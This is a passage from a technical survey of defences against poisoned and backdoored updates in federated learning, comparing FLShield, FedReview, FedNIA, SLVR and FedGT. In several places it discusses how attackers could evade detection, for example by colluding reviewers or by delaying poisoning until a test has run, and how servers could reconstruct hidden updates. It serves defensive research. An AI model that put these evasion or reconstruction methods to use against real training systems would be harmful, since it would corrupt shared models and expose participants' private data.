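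Despite its name, the one-class-expert split gives every client some images from the other classes. Kabir and colleagues did not test clients with only one class, like those in Fung and colleagues' digit experiment. FLShield would probably struggle with such clients, because their updates tend to make the model worse at other digits and would get negative worst-class scores. Mixing updates would help only if the mixture included clients with the other digits, but it gives most weight to similar updates.

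FLShield also always discards half of the mixtures. In the version with one mixture per update, it therefore discards half of the honest updates in every round without an attack.

The results on backdoors are surprising, since the validators' clean examples do not contain the attacker's trigger. Kabir and colleagues attribute them to the way a malicious client trains. Each poisoned example in its batches of 64 replaces a clean one, so its model improves less on ordinary data than an honest client's does. With only four poisoned examples per batch, an attacker could get into the top half, but the backdoor then worked 3.3% of the time even under the plain mean. An attacker who trained longer on clean examples might make up the difference, which would make the update much harder to detect.

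### Dishonest reviewers

A dishonest reviewer in FedReview can send a false count and a false ranking. In the experiments, malicious reviewers ranked every poisoned update above every honest one. The median and the vote can withstand these false reports as long as most reviewers are honest.

Whether most reviewers are honest depends on which clients are selected. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, at least five of ten randomly chosen reviewers will be malicious in about 2.5% of rounds. The figure rises to 14% with 30 malicious clients and 36% with 40. Zheng and Li report that over 99% of rounds are safe with 20 malicious clients, because they count a tie as safe. The number of poisoned updates also varies from round to round, and one bad round can do a lot of damage. With five poisoned updates out of ten and λ = 5, the plain mean moves the model back twice as far as an honest round would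 advance it.

FedReview's accuracy on Purchase-100 was about 83% with 20% malicious clients, but fell to 43% with 30% and to 0.6% with 40%. Lowering k from 1 to 0.5, which makes reviewers count more updates as suspicious, raised accuracy to 75% with 30% malicious clients but only to 3% with 40%. The pattern was similar on EMNIST. The server's operator would have to suspect a large attack in advance to choose the lower k.

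A dishonest minority of reviewers can still do some harm. In the earlier example, the reviewers counted three suspicious updates when only two were poisoned, so the server also discarded an honest one. If the honest reviewers split their third votes among several clients, three or four colluding reviewers can decide which honest client to exclude. They could keep a client with rare data out of the model.

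In FLShield, the server averages the validators' scores, so it must remove outliers to stop a single absurd report from changing the ranking. Kabir and colleagues tested this filter against an attack that relabelled cars as trucks. Dishonest validators changed their true reports just enough to move malicious mixtures into the top half. Without the filter, the server rejected only 10% of malicious updates, and the model recognised 16% of cars. With it, the server rejected all of them, and the model recognised 83% of cars.

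The dishonest validators therefore have to keep their reports close to the honest ones while reversing the ranking, which is difficult if the malicious mixtures are clearly worse. They had some success only with a backdoor attack on the version with clusters. In that case, the server missed 10% of the malicious updates, but the backdoor worked only 2.5% of the time. A second attack, which used optimisation to find the best false reports, had no success.

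FLShield assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Kabir and colleagues found no noticeable loss of performance on Fashion-MNIST when up to 45% were malicious. But if attackers send more than half of the updates in a round, a server that keeps the top half of the mixtures must accept some malicious updates. When the server draws 25 clients from 100, of whom 40 are malicious, attackers are in the majority in about 12% of rounds. The experiments may not have included such rounds. In several tests the server accepted exactly 86.67% of honest updates, or 13 out of 15, which suggests that each round had ten attackers among 25 clients.

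Some systems have no central server to choose the reviewers. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every client checks every update, and an update needs more than half the votes. If 40% of the clients are malicious and always vote against honest updates, an honest update needs approval from more than five sixths of the honest clients. *PoCQ* (2026) addresses validators who collude to give honest clients bad reviews. For each decision, validators publish evidence that other clients can recompute or challenge. FedReview's server cannot check a reviewer's ranking this way because it has no access to the data behind the ranking.

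### What reviewing costs

An ordinary round with ten clients involves 20 model transfers, ten in each direction. In FedReview, each of the ten reviewers also downloads ten updates and the current global model, which adds 110 transfers. If a model is 10 megabytes, as in the BaFFLe experiments, each reviewer downloads 110 megabytes per round. With 30 clients and 30 reviewers, as in the FEMNIST experiments, the review adds 930 transfers.

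Reviewing also takes substantial computation. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much work as evaluating it, so training for five epochs takes a client about as much work as evaluating its data 15 times. A reviewer does ten such evaluations. Zheng and Li consider this overhead the main drawback of FedReview, and suggest shrinking the models or training for fewer rounds. In most of their experiments, FedReview was still much more accurate than the other defences after 40 rounds instead of 100.

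FLShield can require even more communication if the server builds one mixture per update. With 25 updates and 20 validators, it sends 25 mixtures to each validator, or 500 per round. Clustering leaves at least two mixtures and at most half as many as there are clients. A validator uses at most 30 examples per class, or 300 for ten classes, which limits the computation. Clients also hold back 30% of their data for validation, but Kabir and colleagues report that this did not reduce the model's performance.

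Mixing reduces what other clients can learn from an update, while *SLVR* (2025) has clients check one another's updates under cryptography.

### Testing on random noise

A server without data can also make up its own test inputs. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, use random noise. The server feeds 100 noise inputs to each client's model and to the current global model, and records the average activation (output value) of every neuron. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the global model's activations. If the autoencoder reconstructs a client's activations badly, that client's model responds to noise differently from the global model. The server rejects the client if

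reconstruction error > mean error + 2 × standard deviation

The clients do no extra work, and no client sees another's update. The server has to train the autoencoder further in every round, which takes considerably more computation than plain averaging.

Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, non-IID data and up to 20% malicious clients. The attacks were corrupted images, flipped labels and backdoors. FedNIA ranked first against all of them, but its lead was not statistically significant over RFA on backdoors or over FLAME, a clustering-based defence, on flipped labels. They also tested adaptive attackers, but these did not know which defence the server was using.

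The cutoff limits how many attackers FedNIA can remove, because fewer than a fifth of any set of numbers can be more than two standard deviations above the mean. With 50 clients, the server can reject at most nine per round, so when ten were malicious, at least one must have got through every time. This evidently did little harm in the experiments, but if 40% of clients were malicious, more than half of the attackers would get through. A cutoff of one standard deviation would raise the limit to just under half of the clients, but Hallaji and colleagues found that it also rejected many more honest ones.

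Noise has no correct label, so the server cannot use it to calculate an error rate or a loss. It can measure only how unusual a model is, and an honest client with unusual data may look more suspicious than a careful attacker. Hallaji and colleagues acknowledge that extreme data imbalance could be a problem.

A harmful change can also leave the activations almost the same. Suppose an attacker takes an honestly trained digit classifier and swaps the output weights for 1 and 7. The model now labels nearly every 1 as a 7 and nearly every 7 as a 1, so even a few labelled examples of either digit would show a large increase in loss. But on noise, every neuron before the output layer behaves exactly as it did, and only two of several hundred average activations are swapped. If the honest model gave 1 and 7 similar average scores on noise, FedNIA would have almost nothing to detect.

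## Testing updates that the server may not see: SLVR

FLShield hides a client's update from the other clients, but its server still receives every update and could try to reconstruct training images from them. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. It also disables most of the defences described so far, because RONI, ERR, LFR and Zeno all evaluate updates one by one. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) lists leave-one-out testing, Zeno and Krum among the methods that cannot run under secure aggregation.

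Two methods can test updates that the server may not see individually. In *SLVR*, several parties jointly compute each update's score on the clients' private data without any of them seeing the update or the data. In FedGT, which uses fewer resources, the server sees and tests the summed updates of small groups of clients.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 want to send the values 5, 3 and 4. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 20, clients 1 and 3 on −7, and clients 2 and 3 on 11. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the secret to its value and the other subtracts it.

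| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +20 − 7 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | −20 + 11 | −6 |
| 3 | 4 | +7 − 11 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server learns that the total is 12, but it can't infer anything else from the individual values it receives, because the masks could have been any numbers. In a real system, every parameter gets its own masks.

If client 3 loses its connection before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel. The server then gets 18 − 6 = 12, although the two remaining updates add up to 8. Practical protocols therefore let the other clients help the server remove the leftover masks.

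### Why leaving one client out reveals its update

It might seem that the server could run LFR by asking for two secure sums, one with client i and one without. But if A is the mean of all n updates and B is the mean without client i, then

x_i = n·A − (n − 1)·B

In the example, A is 4 and the mean without client 1 is 3.5, so the server can calculate client 1's update as 3·4 − 2·3.5 = 5. The two models that LFR compares therefore reveal a client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

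The server can still test the combined model, as in BaFFLe, but it has to accept or reject the whole round. Some defences that compare updates with one another also work on hidden updates. RFA, for example, approximates its median with several secure sums per round. In a 2021 protocol by So, Güler and Avestimehr, the server learns the distances between the updates and applies Multi-Krum to them, though it is unclear how much those distances reveal. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes PEAR, which weights encrypted updates by their similarity. None of these comparison-based defences measures how an update changes the model's error or loss.

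### Proving something about a hidden update

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the server that its hidden update satisfies some condition without revealing anything else about the update. A common condition is a limit on the update's norm, or length, which stops a single client from dominating the mean with a very large update.

However, a norm limit does not restrict the update's direction. An honest gradient g and its reversal −g have the same length, so if one passes, the other does too. A backdoor update can also be short enough to pass.

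A client could prove that its update meets a more informative condition, such as that of Zeno++, which compares the update with a gradient v computed on validation examples. But to construct an ordinary proof, the client has to know v, and a malicious client could then design an update that agrees with v but does harm elsewhere.

*SLVR* criticises earlier systems that check hidden updates, including RoFL, EIFFeL and ELSA, because they support only a limited range of checks and often depend on public validation data. The clients' own examples would make a better validation set, but they are private. If one client's update is tested on another client's examples, neither client knows both the update and the examples, so neither can prove the resulting accuracy alone.

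### Computing a score from shares

SLVR uses secure multi-party computation, a set of methods by which several parties calculate a result from secret inputs. The clients split their updates and validation examples into random-looking pieces called secret shares and distribute them among the parties that do the computing. In outline, a test of accuracy then works as follows:

1. The parties use their shares to run each updated model on the validation examples.
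2. They compare the predictions with the correct labels, which are also in shares, and count the matches.
3. They use the resulting scores to decide which updates to accept.
4. They add up the accepted updates and reveal the sum.

ABY³, a 2018 protocol by Mohassel and Rindal that *SLVR* cites, shows how parties can multiply numbers they do not know. Suppose a model's weight is w = 5 and a pixel in a private image is x = 3. The owners split them into three shares each:

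w = 9 − 6 + 2 and x = 1 + 4 − 2

The first party gets the first and second shares of both numbers, the second party gets the second and third, and the third party gets the third and first. Each party is missing one share of each number, so it cannot work out either of them. Multiplying the two sums gives nine small products, and for each product at least one party holds both factors:

- Party 1 computes 9·1 + 9·4 + (−6)·1 = 39.
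- Party 2 computes (−6)·4 + (−6)·(−2) + 2·4 = −4.
- Party 3 computes 2·(−2) + 2·1 + 9·(−2) = −20.

The results add up to 15, which is w·x. The parties keep these results secret at this stage and use them as new shares in the next calculation. A classifier consists largely of such multiplications and additions.

If two of the three parties collude, they have all three shares and can read every update and every validation example. SLVR likewise relies on an honest majority of the parties holding shares. This is different from requiring an honest majority of clients, because privacy depends on whether the parties holding shares collude, regardless of how many clients send malicious updates.

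The parties can also make the decision in step 3 without revealing the scores. If b_i is 1 for an accepted update and 0 for a rejected one, they can compute

b_1·u_1 + b_2·u_2 + … + b_n·u_n

from shares of the b's and the u's. Only the sum has to become public.

### False validation data

A reviewer in FedReview can lie about its results, whereas a validating client in a system like SLVR does not report a score, because the parties calculate the score from the client's examples. The client can still contribute examples with false labels, which cryptography cannot detect.

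This does limited damage if the attackers contribute a small share of the data. Suppose 30% of the images of 1s in the validation set are labelled 7. An honest model that recognises every 1 will score 70% on these images, and a poisoned model that labels every 1 as a 7 will score 30%, so the test still ranks the honest model higher.

The result is different when the attackers hold most of the examples of a class. In the handwritten-digit test by Fung and colleagues, one honest client had correctly labelled 1s and five attackers had 1s relabelled as 7s. If all six contributed equally to a shared validation set, five sixths of its 1s would be labelled 7. The poisoned model would score 83% on these 1s and the honest model 17%. A defence would have to limit the influence of each client's examples or compare the scores from different clients, as FLShield does when it removes outliers.

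### Attacks, changing data and cost

*SLVR* reports its largest advantage over existing methods, up to 50%, against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs updates to get past the defence. Private validation data plausibly helps here, as it does in BaFFLe, because the attacker cannot test an update on the examples used to score it.

*SLVR* also reports stable training when the clients' data changes over time. If clients switch from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, a fixed validation set of handwritten digits can't measure how much their updates improve the model on the photographs. SLVR can replace old validation examples with new ones from the clients. As with RONI and LFR, the first clients to switch may still get poor scores.

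These tests take far more computation and communication than the same tests on updates the server can see. With 20 updates and 100 validation examples, the parties have to run a model on shares 2,000 times per round. In a protocol like ABY³, they can add shares without communicating, but they have to exchange messages after each layer of multiplications. Comparing two numbers takes more communication, because the parties have to work with individual bits. A neural network requires many comparisons, both inside the network and to pick the most likely label. Cross-entropy loss also requires a logarithm, which parties usually approximate, so accuracy often takes less work to compute, although loss detects smaller changes.

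### Testing groups of clients

Group testing began in 1943 as a way to find the few defective members of a large population. For example, a laboratory can mix several blood samples and test the mixture for an infection. If the result is negative, the laboratory doesn't need to test those samples individually.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies this to federated learning. The server assigns the clients to overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each group, so it learns each group's combined model but no individual one. It tests the combined models and uses the pattern of results to infer which clients are malicious. It then excludes those clients and continues training with ordinary secure aggregation.

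The server tests the groups on 100 examples of its own, so FedGT, unlike SLVR, needs data that resembles the clients'. It measures accuracy if it expects an untargeted attack, or how many examples of the attacked class the model recognises if it expects a targeted one. It also reduces the weights of each model's last layer to a single number, since groups with the same number of malicious clients tend to have similar values. It then clusters the groups by these two measurements and treats the cluster with the best average performance as clean and all other groups as contaminated.

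The best cluster always passes, so if every group contains an attacker, the server still clears the least damaged groups and the malicious clients in them.

### From groups to individuals

In an example from Xhemrishi and colleagues, five clients are split into two overlapping groups, the first with clients 1, 2 and 4 and the second with clients 2, 3 and 5. Suppose the first group tests as contaminated and the second as clean. If the tests are reliable, clients 2, 3 and 5 are honest, and at least one of clients 1 and 4 is malicious. The server needs to test another group that contains only one of these two to tell them apart.

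The tests can be wrong, so FedGT calculates probabilities instead. If each client has a 20% chance of being malicious and each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, the probabilities after the two tests are as follows:

| Client | Groups | Probability of being malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Contaminated group only | 49% each |
| 2 | Both groups | 5% |
| 3 and 5 | Clean group only | 2.5% each |

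The server does not know in advance how many clients are malicious, so it estimates this from the number of clean groups. One version of FedGT excludes the estimated number of clients, starting with the most suspicious. The other excludes every client whose suspicion exceeds a threshold, so it may exclude more.

### Results with 15 clients

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT with 15 clients in eight groups of four, so each client was in about two groups on average. The server ran the group test only once, in the first or fifth round. The table shows results for two targeted attacks, in which malicious clients relabelled horses as deer on CIFAR-10 and melanomas as harmless moles on ISIC2019, a collection of skin images. All figures are percentages. The oracle is again given the identities of the malicious clients.

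| Method | Horses labelled as deer, 3 malicious | Horses labelled as deer, 5 malicious | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 5 malicious | Melanomas labelled as moles, 5 malicious | ISIC2019 balanced accuracy, 5 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6 | 38.4 | 78.1 | 38.7 | 60.3 |
| RFA | 11.1 | 25.2 | 79.7 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| FedGT, estimated number | 4.3 | 18.6 | 79.5 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| FedGT, threshold | 4.9 | 5.3 | 76.5 | 17.7 | 54.9 |
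| Oracle | 3.6 | 3.7 | 80.5 | 20.0 | 61.0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each class, so common conditions do not dominate it. With five malicious clients, the threshold version prevented most of the effect of both attacks, but it also lowered general accuracy because it excluded more of the honest clients. The other version kept accuracy higher but prevented less of the attacks' effect.

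The server had a considerable advantage in these tests because it scored the groups on the class under attack. Xhemrishi and colleagues reply that a server could monitor every class. But a random sample of 100 images from ten classes contains about ten of each, so one image changes the result for a class by about ten percentage points. Some honest groups will therefore score badly on some class by chance.

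Against an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, in which five clients shifted every label by one, accuracy was 49.1% without a defence, 71.7% and 76.8% with the two versions of FedGT, and 78.5% with RFA. The clients had similar data, so the malicious models stood out and a median could suppress them without validation data. In the journal version, *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025), Multi-Krum did very badly against the horse attack, even though the researchers gave it the true number of malicious clients.

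On the skin images, the clients' data differed widely, and FedGT excluded honest clients even without an attack. The server had scored the groups on how well they recognised melanomas, so it excluded clients whose data made the model miss them. The share of melanomas labelled as moles fell from 25.9% to about 16%, but balanced accuracy also fell, from 63.3% to 62.9% or 60.7%, depending on the version. These figures come from a single run.

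A single test also works only if malicious clients are already sending bad updates when it runs. Xhemrishi and colleagues assume that the attacker poisons a client's dataset before training begins and cannot change the client's behaviour later, which they consider realistic for hospitals and banks. An attacker who controls the client's program could send honest updates until the test is over.

### Group size and privacy

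The sums for overlapping groups can together reveal more than each sum does alone. If the server learns the sum for clients 1 to 4 and the sum for clients 1 to 3, it can subtract the second from the first to get client 4's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore choose groups so that no combination of the sums involves fewer than r clients. They prove that FedGT then gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among r clients.

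With 15 clients in groups of four, r is 4, so each client's update is hidden among only four updates instead of the usual 15. In a larger test, 30 clients formed 12 groups of six, and r was 6. The guarantee also assumes that clients keep their updates from the server. If three of the four clients in a group shared their updates with the server, it could subtract them from the group's sum to obtain the fourth.

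Larger groups give more privacy but are more likely to include an attacker. If three of 15 clients are malicious, a random group of two has a 63% chance of containing none of them, compared with 36% for a group of four and 8% for a group of eight. A poisoned update also makes up a smaller part of a larger group's model, so its effect is harder to measure.

More malicious clients also make a clean group less likely. With five, a group of four is clean only 15% of the time. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose their groups so that, with up to five malicious clients, the chance of all eight groups being contaminated was at most 20%.

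The test adds little communication. With eight groups of four, clients make 32 uploads instead of 15, about twice as many as in a normal round, and only in the round with the test. RFA needs about three times the normal communication in every round. In large systems, calculating the probabilities is a greater obstacle because the exact method considers every possible pattern of test results. Eight groups have 256 possible patterns, 12 have 4,096, and 20 have more than a million. The journal version therefore limits its claims to systems with fewer than 50 clients and leaves phones to future work.

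### Repeated group tests

Testing in several rounds gives the server more evidence about each client. In *Detect & Score*, the server assigned 15 clients to different groups in each of 20 rounds and combined the results. With three attackers and IID data from CIFAR-10, the F1 score for identifying the attackers rose from 0.77 in the best single round to 1.00. With non-IID data, it rose only from 0.37 to 0.54.

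A different scoring method worked better on the non-IID data, with an F1 score of 0.87. It compares the groups' models in pairs, both within a round and between neighbouring rounds, then adds points to the clients in the better group and subtracts points from those in the worse one. Like FedVal, it scores clients relative to one another, so it does not have to determine whether any particular group is clean.

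*SMTFL* (2025) also uses repeated tests, on groups of three clients. If a group's combined gradient lowers the global model's performance by more than a set tolerance, all three clients get a bad score for that round, including any honest ones. The server can then put them in different groups. An honest client's score will usually recover in groups without malicious clients, while a malicious client will keep damaging the groups it joins. The server removes a client once its score falls below a threshold.

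Repeating the tests weakens the privacy guarantee. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so the server can combine sums from different rounds almost as if they came from the same one. Suppose it learns the sum for clients 1 and 2 in one round, for clients 1 and 3 in the next, and for clients 2 and 3 in the one after that. If the three models have barely changed, then

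model of client 1 ≈ (first sum + second sum − third sum) / 2

No single round revealed it. *Detect & Score* leaves open how to choose groups that remain safe over many rounds.
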